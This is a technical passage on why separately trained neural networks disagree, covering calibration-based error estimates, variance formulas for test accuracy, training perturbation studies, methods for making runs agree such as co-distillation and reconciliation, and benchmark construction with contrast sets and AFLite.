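The result is appealing in practice because it seems to let us estimate a network's error rate without labels, by training the network twice and counting the disagreements on new data. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this is circular. The estimate is reliable only if the votes are calibrated on the new data, and checking that requires the labels the method was supposed to replace. They also find that calibration deteriorates as the networks disagree more, even on data of the same kind as the training set, so it may not carry over from familiar data.

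Jiang and colleagues accepted the point about labels after reading a preprint of the note. They added it as a caveat to their final version, writing that needing labelled data would "defeat the purpose" of the method. They maintain that calibration can probably be assumed on familiar data. The two positions are partly compatible, since most test images are easy and the total can be right even if the votes on contested images are unreliable. Finding reference points, however, depends on the contested images.

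Kirsch and Gal also show that the theorem is less deep than it looks. Expected disagreement is

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_k v_k(x)^2\Big],$$

which is the error rate the recipe would have if the correct labels were themselves drawn at random according to the vote shares. Calibration means that, on average, the labels do behave this way, so the equality follows almost at once. Nothing in the argument requires several networks. It applies equally to one network that outputs probabilities and picks its label at random according to them.

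Kirsch and Gal also distinguish two sources of uncertainty. An image may be ambiguous in itself, like a blurred animal that could be a cat or a dog, or the training data may contain too little information to determine its label. The disagreement rate adds the two together, so an evenly split vote could come from either. They expect ambiguity to dominate on familiar data, while lack of information can dominate on unfamiliar data. Networks trained with a new recipe would probably still disagree on a benchmark item that is ambiguous in itself, while more training data could resolve disagreement caused by missing information.

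### Predicting the spread of test accuracy

Jordan used the same condition to explain why test accuracy varies from run to run. Take two classes again, and an image for which a share $q$ of runs vote "cat". Its per-example error rate $\varepsilon$ is $1-q$ if it is a cat and $q$ if it is a dog, so in either case

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon) = q(1-q).$$

Calibration makes the average error rate equal to the average of $2q(1-q)$. The average of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$ is therefore exactly half the average error rate. By the earlier formula for independent errors, which fitted Jordan's fully trained runs, the variance of the error rate on a test set of $n$ images is this average divided by $n$:

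$$\text{variance} \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}.$$

For an error rate of 5% on 10,000 images, this gives $0.05/20{,}000 = 2.5 \times 10^{-6}$, or a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points.

Jordan's full theorem does not assume independence. Averaged over possible test sets, the variance is

$$\frac{\text{err}(\mathcal{A})}{2n} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\text{Var}_h(\text{err}(h)),$$

where $\text{err}(\mathcal{A})$ is the recipe's average error rate and $\text{err}(h)$ is the error rate of a single run $h$ on an unlimited supply of images. The extra term captures real differences in quality between runs. With the standard deviation of 0.033 points that Jordan estimated for fully trained networks, it raises the result in the example only from 0.158 to 0.162 points.

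To test the formula, Jordan divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in all 511 possible ways and treated each division as a separate two-class task. The formula's predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation across tasks. The usual textbook formula, which treats every image as equally likely to be misclassified, predicted the variances with a mean squared error 70 times as large. In the example above, it would give 0.22 points instead of 0.16.

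With $k$ classes, the theory gives only a lower limit on the variance, $\text{err}(\mathcal{A})/(nk)$. The two-class formula is still exact if the votes on each image go to at most two classes, and it overestimates the variance when they are spread over more. Jordan's ten-class networks had an error rate of 5.58%. At that rate, the lower limit on the standard deviation is 0.07 percentage points and the two-class formula gives 0.17, while the observed value was 0.15.

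### Why some disagreement is unavoidable

If a recipe is calibrated and its error rate is 5%, its runs must disagree on 5% of inputs. If the runs always agreed but still made errors, they would be unanimously wrong on some inputs, and calibration requires unanimous votes to be correct. A method that makes runs agree more must therefore either make them more accurate or make their votes a less reliable guide to the chance of being right.

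Some training recipes produce runs that agree closely but are often wrong. Jordan repeatedly trained a regularized linear model on CIFAR-10 and found a standard deviation in accuracy below 0.01 percentage points. If the model mislabels half of the test images, calibration would require a standard deviation of at least 0.22 points. Such a model has a single best solution, which training reaches from any starting point, so its boundary is in practically the same place in every run. That boundary provides excellent reference points, even though the classifier is poor. The risk scores for released prisoners are a milder case, in which two rules from that pool disagreed on 9% of people although the error rate was roughly 35%.

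Disagreement gives a lower bound on error even when the votes are not calibrated. Lei and colleagues prove that a recipe's average accuracy can't exceed the square root of its rate of agreement. If a share $v$ of runs label an input correctly, two runs agree on it with probability at least $v^2$, because they agree whenever both are right. The average of $v$ over inputs is the accuracy, and the average of $v^2$ is at least the square of that, so the rate of agreement is at least the accuracy squared.

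For two classes, Lei and colleagues give a tighter limit. If no run is wrong more than half the time, disagreement is at most what it would be if every input had the same error rate. When runs disagree on 10% of inputs, the error rate must be at least 5%, because at least one of two runs is wrong wherever they disagree. The general result raises this minimum to 5.1%, and the two-class result raises it to 5.3%. The improvement is substantial only when disagreement is high. At 40% disagreement, the two-class result raises the minimum from 20% to 27.6%.

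Given these limits, high disagreement between runs proves that there are many errors, but runs can share any number of errors and still rarely disagree.

Lei and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, which applies when a small part of the training set is enough to reproduce most of the labels that a network trained on all of it would give. They assume that the remaining examples are easier than average. One term of the limit depends only on the share $\eta$ of the training set that is needed, and with plenty of data it is about $8\eta \ln(e/\eta)$. If a tenth of the training set is needed, this term is about 2.6. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit can be informative only if less than about 3% of the training set is enough. The result supports the idea that networks with stable predictions are more accurate, but it can't be used to work out how accurate a particular network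 is.

### What the data leave open

All these averages weight inputs by how often they occur in the data. A blend of a frog and an airplane never occurs, so it has no weight, and every theorem so far holds no matter how the runs label it.

A linear model with two inputs makes this concrete. Suppose every training example lies on the first axis, with the label +1 at the point (1, 0) and −1 at (−1, 0). The model computes the score $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and gradient descent reduces the squared error step by step. Since $x_2$ is zero in every example, changing $w_2$ has no effect on the error, and its gradient is always zero. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ at its random initial value. The final boundary is the line

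$$x_1 + w_2x_2 = 0.$$

If the initial value has a standard normal distribution, half of all runs end with a boundary tilted by more than 34 degrees. A run with $w_2 = 0.67$ and one with $w_2 = -0.67$ give different labels to the point (0.5, 1). On data like the training examples, however, both runs are always right, so their disagreement and error rates are equal because both are zero.

This is the underspecification D'Amour and colleagues described in 2020, in which training can return many models that perform equally well on familiar test data but behave differently elsewhere. The linear example shows one way this happens, which is that the initial weights determine whatever the data leave unconstrained. This supports Katzir and Elovici's suggestion that initial weights determine the boundary where training examples are sparse, although real networks are not linear and the data may constrain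 them indirectly.

The training recipe can make runs agree even where the data don't determine the boundary. Weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the example, it would pull $w_2$ towards zero, and with enough training all runs would end with nearly the same upright boundary. Smaller initial weights would also make the boundaries more alike. With a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, half of them would tilt by less than 4 degrees. Because this agreement comes from the recipe, a reference point that depends on it may fail if someone changes the weight decay.

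### Agreement without calibration

Another branch of theory asks when models must give similar predictions because of how well they were trained. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, consider models that predict a number and measure their disagreement as the average squared difference,

$$D(f_1,f_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f_1(x)-f_2(x))^2\big].$$

The models may come from separate samples of the same kind of data, and nothing coordinates their training.

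The argument starts from the average of the two models, $\bar f = (f_1+f_2)/2$. If MSE is a model's mean squared error, then

$$D(f_1,f_2) = 2\big(\text{MSE}(f_1)+\text{MSE}(f_2)-2\,\text{MSE}(\bar f)\big).$$

For example, if the correct value is 3 and the models predict 2 and 4, each has a squared error of 1 and their average has an error of 0. The formula gives $2(1+1-0) = 4$, which is the squared difference between the predictions. Averaging two models reduces the error by an amount that depends only on how much they differ, so if averaging would hardly help, their predictions must be close.

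The remaining step is to show that averaging can't help much. The average of two networks with $n$ internal units each is itself a network with $2n$ units, since one can run both side by side and average their outputs. It can't do better than the best network of that size. Let $R_n$ be the lowest error that any network with $n$ units can reach. If both models are within $\epsilon$ of it, then

$$D(f_1,f_2) \le 4(R_n - R_{2n} + \epsilon).$$

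Two networks must make similar predictions if both are close to the best possible for their size and if doubling that size would improve the best possible result only slightly. If the task is mostly unpredictable, both can have large errors and still agree.

Eaton and colleagues apply the method to four learning procedures. In the table, $R$ is the lowest error attainable at a given size. For stacking, $R$ is that lowest error averaged over the random draw of base models.

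| Procedure | Limit on the expected squared difference |
|---|---|
| Stacking: a linear combination of $k$ separately trained models | $4(R_k - R_{2k})$ |
| Gradient boosting: $k$ simple models added one after another, each fitted to the remaining error | $32\tau^2/k$, plus terms for imperfect steps |
| Neural networks with $n$ units and a free choice of architecture | $4(R_n - R_{2n} + \epsilon)$ |
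| Regression trees of depth $d$ | $4(R_d - R_{2d} + \epsilon)$ |

The constant $\tau$ measures the total weight that the best combination of simple models needs. For stacking, Eaton and colleagues construct cases that come arbitrarily close to the limit, so the factor of 4 can't be improved.

The result for neural networks is not known to apply to standard deep training. It assumes that each network performs nearly as well as the best network with the same number of units, however those units are connected. Ordinary training fixes the architecture in advance, adjusts the weights by gradient descent and stops at some solution that works well. Nobody knows how far this solution is from the best, so $\epsilon$ is unknown, and any shortfall raises the limit by four times its size.

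Another difficulty is how large a model must be. If the correct values lie between 0 and 1, the error can't fall by 0.01 with every doubling for more than 100 doublings. A suitable size therefore exists below $2^{100}$, but that bound is too large to be of practical help. Eaton and colleagues expect the error to fall much faster, because it typically falls as a power of model size, $n^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The limit then shrinks at the same rate. Halving it takes a network four times as large if $\gamma$ is 0.5, but about a million times as large if $\gamma$ is 0.05.

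They suggest plotting error against model size and choosing a size where the curve is nearly flat. They also argue that developers would usually enlarge a model if that would reduce its error substantially, so models in actual use should tend to agree. This argument is plausible but depends on the same unknown $\epsilon$.

Two classifiers can predict similar probabilities and still assign different labels near the decision boundary. Suppose two models predict the probability that an image shows a cat, label it a cat if that probability is above 0.5, and have an average squared difference of 0.001 between their predictions. Their predictions can then differ by 0.1 or more on at most 10% of images. On the other images, the label can change only if the first model's probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. This range is the boundary region, and every label in it could change. The guarantee is strongest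 for images far from the boundary, where runs already tend to agree.

Eaton and colleagues extend their results to predictions with several components and to other losses, provided the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Cross-entropy, which most image classifiers minimize, doesn't meet this condition if we treat the scores as the predictions, because it flattens out as the scores become more confident.

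### Does width remove the variation?

The anchoring results suggest that larger models should agree more. A simple calculation suggests the same for wider networks. Suppose a network's score is the average of the contributions of $m$ hidden units, and that these vary independently with the initial weights, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$. If the score rises with slope $g$ across the boundary, the boundary shifts from run to run by about

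$$\frac{\sigma}{g\sqrt{m}}.$$

Quadrupling the number of units would halve the shift. This argument is weaker for trained networks, because training adjusts all the units in response to the same errors, so their contributions are no longer independent. A theory of extremely wide networks describes how predictions change under gradient descent, but Eaton and colleagues point out that it mostly describes a single training run and does not directly address whether separate runs agree.

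If the shift vanished with increasing width, the runs would converge on the same predictions. They would then agree on every input, including any they got wrong, so their votes would not be calibrated unless they made no errors. Experiments are needed to determine whether very wide networks keep some variation, lose calibration, or stop making errors.

The available tests can't settle whether width makes runs agree more, beyond reducing their errors. The widest architecture that Lei and colleagues tried had the lowest disagreement but also the lowest error, and calibration alone would produce that pattern. It also differed from the others in more than width. Agreement doesn't always rise with width, and on planes between photographs it dropped as networks widened towards the interpolation threshold. A better test would be to train one architecture at many widths and measure the ratio of disagreement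 to error at each. If the ratio fell as width increased, disagreement would be falling faster than error. A constant ratio would mean that width reduced disagreement only by reducing errors.

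## Experiments that disturb or stabilize training

In a 2021 study of randomness on CIFAR-10, Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would make training produce a different network. They changed the last binary digit of a single initial weight and kept everything else the same. The resulting networks differed about as much as networks trained with different seeds. Because training can amplify such a small difference, it is hard to stabilize a boundary by removing sources of randomness one at a time. Any source that remains may cause about as much variation as all of them together.

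### Initial weights and data order

Researchers have found conflicting results on whether the initial weights or the data order matters more. In *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, the disagreement between 32-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10 was 8.0% when everything varied. Fixing the initial weights lowered it to 5.7%, whereas fixing the data order and augmentation lowered it only to 7.9%. This suggests that initial weights matter more, but Summers and Dinneen found no such difference, and the ResNet-18 networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on 10,000 images disagreed almost equally often in both cases.

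In all three experiments, different initial weights alone produced about as much disagreement as any other source, or more. The experiments conflict only on whether a different data order alone can produce as much. It did for Summers and Dinneen, but in the 2021 experiment it produced only about 70% of the full disagreement. The training recipes also differed, and Jordan's results suggest that a single source produces more of the full variation when training is longer. This conflict hardly matters for choosing reference points, since a new run normally changes both the initial weights and the data order.

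### Noise from hardware and software

*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of deliberate random choices in training from those of rounding differences caused by hardware and software. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, pairwise disagreement was 14.7% with rounding differences alone and 14.9% with deliberate random choices alone. Average accuracy was 76.6% in both cases. In most of the smaller networks tested, rounding had a smaller but still substantial effect.

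Data order can affect training even when it should make no mathematical difference. In one of their experiments, they trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 images in a single batch, so that every step used the same images, and varied only the order of the images within the batch. They used a TPU, a Google chip that repeats a calculation exactly if the inputs arrive in the same order. The sum over the batch should be the same in any order, but the networks still made different predictions because the order affects rounding.

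Zhuang and colleagues also found that accuracy varied much more within some groups of images than overall. They trained networks to detect an attribute in photographs of celebrities and measured how often the networks missed it. The standard deviation of this miss rate was 4.6 times as large for men as overall. They say this is because the data contain few men with the attribute, but miss rates vary more in small groups anyway. The data contain about 17 times as many photographs with the attribute as photographs of men with it. If the test set has similar proportions and each photograph is equally uncertain, group size alone would make the standard deviation about 4.2 times as large.

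In the 2021 experiment, fixing everything except rounding on a graphics processor reduced disagreement from 8.0% to 3.7%, so their conclusion that randomness is not worth controlling unless one controls all of it seems too strong.

### Disturbing a network at a chosen moment

A new seed disturbs training throughout, so it can't reveal when training is most sensitive. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, applied a single disturbance at a chosen time:

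1. Train a network for $t$ steps.
2. Make a copy and change its weights slightly.
3. Train the original and the copy to the end, with the same batches, the same augmentation and exactly repeatable arithmetic.
4. Compare the two finished networks.

Without the change in step 2, the two networks came out identical, so any difference between them must come from that change.

The experiments used two kinds of change: an extra training step on a randomly chosen batch, rescaled to a set size, and the addition of random numbers drawn in the same way as the initial weights. The size of each change is measured relative to the initial weights, so a perturbation of 0.01 is about 1% as large as those weights.

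Their main measure of separation is the loss barrier. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the weights of the two finished networks and $\ell$ the training loss. One moves in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, measures the loss of each network on the way, and compares it with a straight line between the losses at the two ends:

$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\big[\ell(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta') - \alpha\,\ell(\theta) - (1-\alpha)\,\ell(\theta')\big].$$

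If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the loss rises to 1.13 halfway between them, the barrier is 1. If the loss never rises above the line between the two networks' losses, the barrier is zero, and the networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Kwok and colleagues checked 11 evenly spaced points on each path.

For a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, changing the weights by 0.01% at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. Changing just one weight by a comparable proportion also produced one, though this change was much smaller than hardware noise. This agrees with the single-bit result, although the outcome was measured differently.

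Sensitivity then fell quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when applied after 125 of the 25,000 training steps (0.5%), or about a third of the first epoch at 128 images per step. Halfway through training, only changes of about 10% of the initial weights still produced a barrier. At the start, the direction of the change hardly mattered, but later an extra training step had more effect than a random change of the same size.

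Raising the learning rate more slowly at the start of training and using a wider network with fewer layers each made training less sensitive, but even together they did not remove the barriers caused by changes at the start. The paper's main text reports that larger batches made training more stable and weight decay made it less stable, but its appendix reports the opposite for both.

### What a loss barrier leaves out

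A loss barrier describes the separation between two networks in weight space. It does not measure how often they give different labels or how far apart their decision boundaries are.

The loss barrier between two classifiers can be zero even when their boundaries differ. In the earlier example, the boundaries of linear classifiers A and B meet at an angle of 30 degrees. The cross-entropy loss of a linear classifier is a convex function of its weights, so along the straight path from A's weights to B's, the loss never rises above a linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. The barrier between A and B is therefore zero, and it would still be zero if their boundaries met at right angles.

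It can also be high when the boundaries are identical. Consider a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x) = a_1\max(0,w_1x) + a_2\max(0,w_2x).$$

With $w = (1,-1)$ and $a = (1,-1)$, the score is $x$ for every input. Swapping the two units gives $w = (-1,1)$ and $a = (-1,1)$, which leaves the score unchanged. But halfway between these two sets of weights, every weight is zero, so the network gives every input the same score and can't separate any classes.

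To check whether such swaps explained their barriers, Kwok and colleagues reordered one network's hidden units to match the other's as closely as possible. The barriers stayed as high as before. A better matching method might still lower them, but the result suggests that the networks had learned different functions. Networks with higher barriers also differed more in how similarly their last hidden layers represented pairs of inputs. Some networks with a barrier of zero still differed in this way, probably because they treated individual examples differently. None of these measures is a pairwise disagreement rate, so the rapid fall in barriers doesn't show that disagreement fell as quickly.

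### Pretrained starting points

Most practical models today start from pretrained weights, which can make training much less sensitive to small changes. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Changes of up to 1% produced almost no barrier, even at the start of fine-tuning. When they started from a checkpoint taken 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the barriers were closer to those of training from scratch.

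The fine-tuned networks were still far from identical. A change of 0.001% near the start left the two finished sets of weights 39.4 apart, and a change a thousand times as large left them 40.4 apart. In both cases, the two networks stayed in the same basin. "Stable" in this study means that two runs reach the same basin, and networks in one basin could still have many different decision boundaries.

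More pretraining did not always improve stability. Of three BERT checkpoints, the one pretrained longest had the largest barriers on two of five language tasks. OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, was also less stable in some cases when it was fine-tuned on mathematics problems after longer pretraining. Kwok and colleagues suspect that these models had fitted their pretraining data too closely. Both models are small by 2026 standards. No one has measured whether fine-tuned networks share decision boundaries more closely than other networks do.

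### Repeating a run exactly

The most direct way to remove disagreement between trained networks is to fix every source of randomness. Fixing the random seeds is enough on a CPU, but on a GPU the software must also add numbers in the same order each time, which limits the calculation routines it can use.

The extra computing time needed for exact repeatability varies widely, so Summers and Dinneen's figure of 15% doesn't apply generally. Zhuang and colleagues found increases of 1% to 111% across ten common image networks and three graphics processors. A small network with large 7-by-7 filters took about 7.5 times as long on the oldest processor, but only about twice as long on the newest.

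Repeating a training run exactly helps find programming errors or check how someone produced a particular model, but it does not make the recipe less sensitive to small changes. Adding one training image or updating the software could still disturb the first steps of training, when such changes have the most effect.

### Training networks to agree

Other methods leave randomness in place and try to reduce its effect on predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* measures a network's confidence by the gap between the probabilities of its first and second choices. Two networks can label an input differently only if the total difference between their class probabilities is at least as large as the smaller of their two gaps. One can therefore try to reduce disagreement by making each network more confident or by bringing the networks' probabilities closer together.

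To increase confidence, the researchers added a penalty for entropy, which is high when a network spreads its probability over many classes. To bring probabilities together, they used co-distillation, which trains two networks at the same time and penalizes differences between their predictions:

$$L(w_1)+L(w_2)+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\text{KL}(p_i\|q_i)+\text{KL}(q_i\|p_i)\big].$$

Here $L$ is the ordinary training loss, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two networks' class probabilities for image $i$, KL is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's strength. After training, one keeps either network and discards the other.

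The researchers compared single networks from separate runs of this procedure, so the networks had never influenced each other. The results therefore test whether the new procedure is more repeatable, not just whether two jointly trained networks agree. The table gives error and pairwise disagreement in percent, averaged over ten runs. It also includes ordinary distillation from a two-network ensemble.

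| Method | Training cost | CIFAR-10: error, disagreement | CIFAR-100: error, disagreement | ImageNet: error, disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1× | 6.0, 5.7 | 26.7, 26.8 | 24.0, 15.2 |
| Entropy penalty | 1× | 6.0, 5.6 | 26.8, 26.6 | 23.6, 14.9 |
| Distilled ensemble | 3× | 5.4, 4.5 | 23.7, 18.9 | 24.2, 12.9 |
| Co-distillation | 2× | 5.4, 4.3 | 23.4, 17.7 | 23.3, 11.5 |
| Co-distillation with entropy penalty | 2× | 5.4, 4.2 | 23.5, 17.1 | 23.4, 11.1 |

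The entropy penalty had little effect by itself. This is unsurprising, because a network can become more confident on both sides of its boundary without moving it. Co-distillation reduced disagreement by a quarter to a third. It doubled the compute needed for training but added none when the network is in use.

Disagreement fell much more than error did, so the runs must share more of their mistakes. On CIFAR-100, when an ordinary network misclassified an image, a second run gave the same wrong label 31% of the time, and this rose to 51% with co-distillation and the entropy penalty. Even with fewer errors overall, the share of all images that two runs mislabeled in the same way rose from about 8% to 12%. Agreement between these networks is therefore weaker evidence that a label is right. Calibration across runs got worse, even though each network's own confidence became better calibrated.

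Weight decay, by contrast, increased agreement mostly by reducing errors. On CIFAR-10, ordinary networks had disagreement and error rates of 8.4% without weight decay, and both fell to about 6% with it.

### Averaging, and pushing networks apart

Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces disagreement, because their random deviations partly cancel. If the deviations are independent, averaging $K$ networks divides their typical size by $\sqrt{K}$. *Anti-Distillation* (Shamir and Coviello, 2020) tested this on a system that predicts how often people click on advertisements, trained on hundreds of billions of examples. The predictions of two single networks differed by 11.25% on average, relative to the size of the predictions. Two averages of three networks each differed by 6.5%, which matches the formula.

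Anti-distillation tries to improve on this by making the networks in an ensemble less alike. It adds a penalty on the correlation between their scores:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\sum_{i<j}C_{ij}^2, \qquad C_{ij}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\tau=1}^{k}z_{i\tau}z_{j\tau},$$

where $z_{i\tau}$ is network $i$'s score for example $\tau$ in a batch of $k$. The idea is that networks with different solutions cover more of the possible solutions, so that their average changes less from one training to the next. This is almost the reverse of co-distillation, which makes networks alike so that one of them can represent both.

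On MNIST, ensembles of two networks gave different labels to 0.64% of images without the penalty and to between 0.35% and 0.38% with it, unless the penalty was very strong. Accuracy stayed at 99.2%. Predicted probabilities differed less between ensembles of two networks with the penalty than between ensembles of eight without it.

The drawback was clearer on the advertising data. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the difference between predictions fell from 6.5% to 4.7%, but the loss on the predicted probabilities rose by 0.38%. Replacing the three networks with a single one would have raised the loss by only 0.22%, although the single network was much worse at ranking advertisements. With $\lambda = 5$, the difference fell to 2.9% and the loss rose by 4.7%.

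Some of this gain may arise because networks can also reduce the penalty by keeping all their scores close to zero, and these flatter predictions would vary less. When Shamir and Coviello subtracted each network's average score before computing the correlation, the difference fell only to 6.1%, with almost no increase in loss. Any form of averaging also requires more computation per prediction, since every network in the ensemble must produce an output.

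### Reconciling finished models

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, correct the predictions of trained models without changing how the models are trained. Their most effective method, pairwise reconciliation, finds the two models that disagree most and selects the examples on which one predicts a clearly higher probability than the other. The two models can't both match the actual share of positive cases in that group, so labelled validation data can show which is worse. The method then shifts the worse model's predictions towards the labels and the average prediction of all the models.

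For example, suppose that model A predicts an average of 70% for such a group and model B predicts 50%, while 55% of the cases are positive and the average over all models is 60%. Model A is further from the labels. With equal weight on the labels and the average, its predictions move by

$$0.5\,(0.55-0.70)+0.5\,(0.60-0.70) = -0.125,$$

to an average of 57.5%. The method keeps this correction only if it reduces the error on the validation group, and applies the same shift to new cases where A exceeds B in the same way. It then moves on to other pairs.

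Haghighat and colleagues tried this on four datasets about people, with information such as income or whether they reoffended. Each pool contained 25 models of different types. The share of cases on which two models' probabilities differed by more than five percentage points fell by 91% to almost 100%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% relative to a plain average of the models.

The experiments also included two supporting methods. Local patching adjusts a model's prediction for a new case when the model is consistently too high or too low on the most similar validation examples. Used alone, it reduced disagreement by only 19% to 40% and slightly lowered accuracy. Outlier correction changes labels that strongly conflict with the pool's combined predictions. It is riskier, because it may change an unusual label that was correct.

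Reconciliation needs no retraining, but it needs labelled data, and correcting a new case requires predictions from both models in a pair. One can train a single model to imitate the final consensus, but this may introduce new differences. The experiments measured agreement only within each pool. They did not test whether a second pool, reconciled with other validation data, would reach the same consensus, which is what matters for a reference point.

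### Repeating a run or stabilizing a recipe

In the earlier example, every run of a recipe tilts the boundary by 30 degrees in a random direction, which shows how these kinds of stability differ. Fixing the seed reproduces the same tilt, but its direction is still arbitrary. A point on that boundary is a good reference point for exact repetitions of the run but may be a poor one for any other run.

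Averaging the scores of several runs makes the tilts cancel. The boundary typically tilts by about 7 degrees when 25 runs are averaged, and by about 3 degrees with 100. With more runs, it approaches an upright boundary that depends on the recipe, not the seeds. Two large ensembles trained with the same recipe would therefore have boundaries close together, and points near one would usually be near the other.

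Averaging over training runs fixes the position of the decision boundary much sooner than the labels of the inputs closest to it, and labels at the boundary itself would remain uncertain. If 60% of runs classify an image as a cat and the rest as a dog, a majority vote of 25 runs will be "cat" about 85% of the time. If only 51% classify it as a cat, a majority vote needs about 10,000 runs to be 98% reliable.

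Co-distillation and anti-distillation change the training recipe, so the boundary they stabilize may differ from the average boundary of ordinary runs. The experiments measured predictions on test data, which can't show whether a point near that average boundary is also near the boundary of co-distilled runs. Anyone who adopts such a method would have to select the reference points again.

A boundary that a training recipe produces consistently can also be wrong. For example, most of Jordan's runs misclassified test image 776. If nearly all of those runs chose the same wrong class, a large enough ensemble would give that wrong answer almost every time. Reconciliation also can't find an error that all the models share, because it starts from their disagreements, as Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge.

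## Boundary examples as benchmark items

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items for comparing models. Once most models score near the maximum, their scores no longer separate them, and the benchmark's designers need harder items. Items near a boundary are an obvious choice, but there are two kinds of boundary. The task's true boundary is where people judge that the correct label changes. Each trained model also has a learned boundary, which may be in a different place. For example, a clear photograph of a dragonfly that any person would recognise may lie at the edge of the region that one network labels "dragonfly".

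### Items that people edit

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that dataset builders edit some test items by hand, altering each just enough to change the correct label. An original item and its edited versions make up a contrast set. One of their datasets asks which of two events came first. In the original sentence, an astronaut's career took a normal course once NASA had picked her, and replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. In another dataset, a model judges whether a sentence is true of two photographs, and experts changed "dogs" to "cats" or replaced one of the photographs.

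Formally, the true boundary around an item $x$ is the set of all nearby inputs with their correct labels,

$$\{(x',y') : d(x,x') < \delta\},$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance, and a contrast set is a sample from it. Text has no obvious measure of distance, so the experts judged for themselves whether an edit was small. The method is almost the opposite of making adversarial examples, which leave the correct label unchanged.

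The editors did not look at any model's answers while editing, because this would have drawn them towards that model's weaknesses. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 of them took an expert between 17 and 50 hours. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets and tested one leading model of the time on each. The table gives five of the results in percent. Consistency is the share of contrast sets in which the model got every item right, including the original.

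| Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Which event came first? (MATRES) | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| Is a sentence true of two photographs? (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Questions about numbers in a text (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Which word does a phrase belong to? (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

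A model has more chances to fail on a set with more edits, so the consistency figures can't be compared across all rows. The film reviews and the phrase task have one edit per original. If a model's errors on originals and edits were independent, its consistency on these tasks would be the product of its accuracies on the two. That product is $0.938 \times 0.842$, or 79%, for film reviews, close to the observed 77.8%. For the phrase task it is 30%, far above the observed 17.3%.

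The phrase task uses sentences such as "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", where the last phrase modifies the verb in the first and the noun in the second. If both scores come from the same 150 sentences, the parser got exactly one of the two versions right in about 76% of pairs. A parser that attached the phrase to the same word regardless of what the phrase contained would be expected to produce this pattern, and Gardner and colleagues interpret the result the same way. A parser of the same design had scored 95.7% on a standard test.

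The researchers took the tests themselves on four datasets to check that the edits had not simply made the items harder or unclear. Nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4, 1.2, 3.0 and 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points. These models date from 2020 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge current models.

A contrast set also provides much of what a reference point needs. If a model labels both the original and the edited input correctly, a small edit in the direction the expert chose has changed its label between the right two classes. The test therefore measures nearness, classes and direction together instead of assuming them. However, nearness here is a human judgement, and a one-word edit may move the input a long way in a model's internal representation.

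A model that fails a contrast set has its decision boundary in the wrong place there, but a model that passes may too, because nobody can edit an item in every possible way, as Gardner and colleagues acknowledge. A model retrained with the same recipe might also fail different sets, which testing one model per dataset can't show. The items would still be valid, because their labels don't come from any model.

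### Items that a model gets wrong

Editing by hand is slow, and experts can only test for weaknesses that they think of. An alternative is to start with a large collection and let a model's performance determine which items to keep. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced an algorithm for this called AFLite, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it more widely. It works as follows:

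1. Train a model on a small part of the data, then use its last internal layer to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
2. Split these items at random many times. For each split, train a simple linear classifier on one part and predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the items with the highest scores, as long as they exceed a set threshold, and repeat with what remains.

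The aim is to remove items that a model can get right through a shortcut, such as a word that occurs mostly with one label. Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table shows accuracy in percent for people and for BERT and its successor RoBERTa, each trained and tested on the remaining items. The human score comes from the annotators' original labels. ESIM is an older network.

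| Model used for filtering | BERT | RoBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 92.6 | 88.1 |
| ESIM | 74.7 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| BERT | 61.8 | 71.4 | 80.3 |
| RoBERTa | 57.0 | 62.6 | 77.8 |

Repetition matters. When the researchers removed the same number of items in one pass with a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

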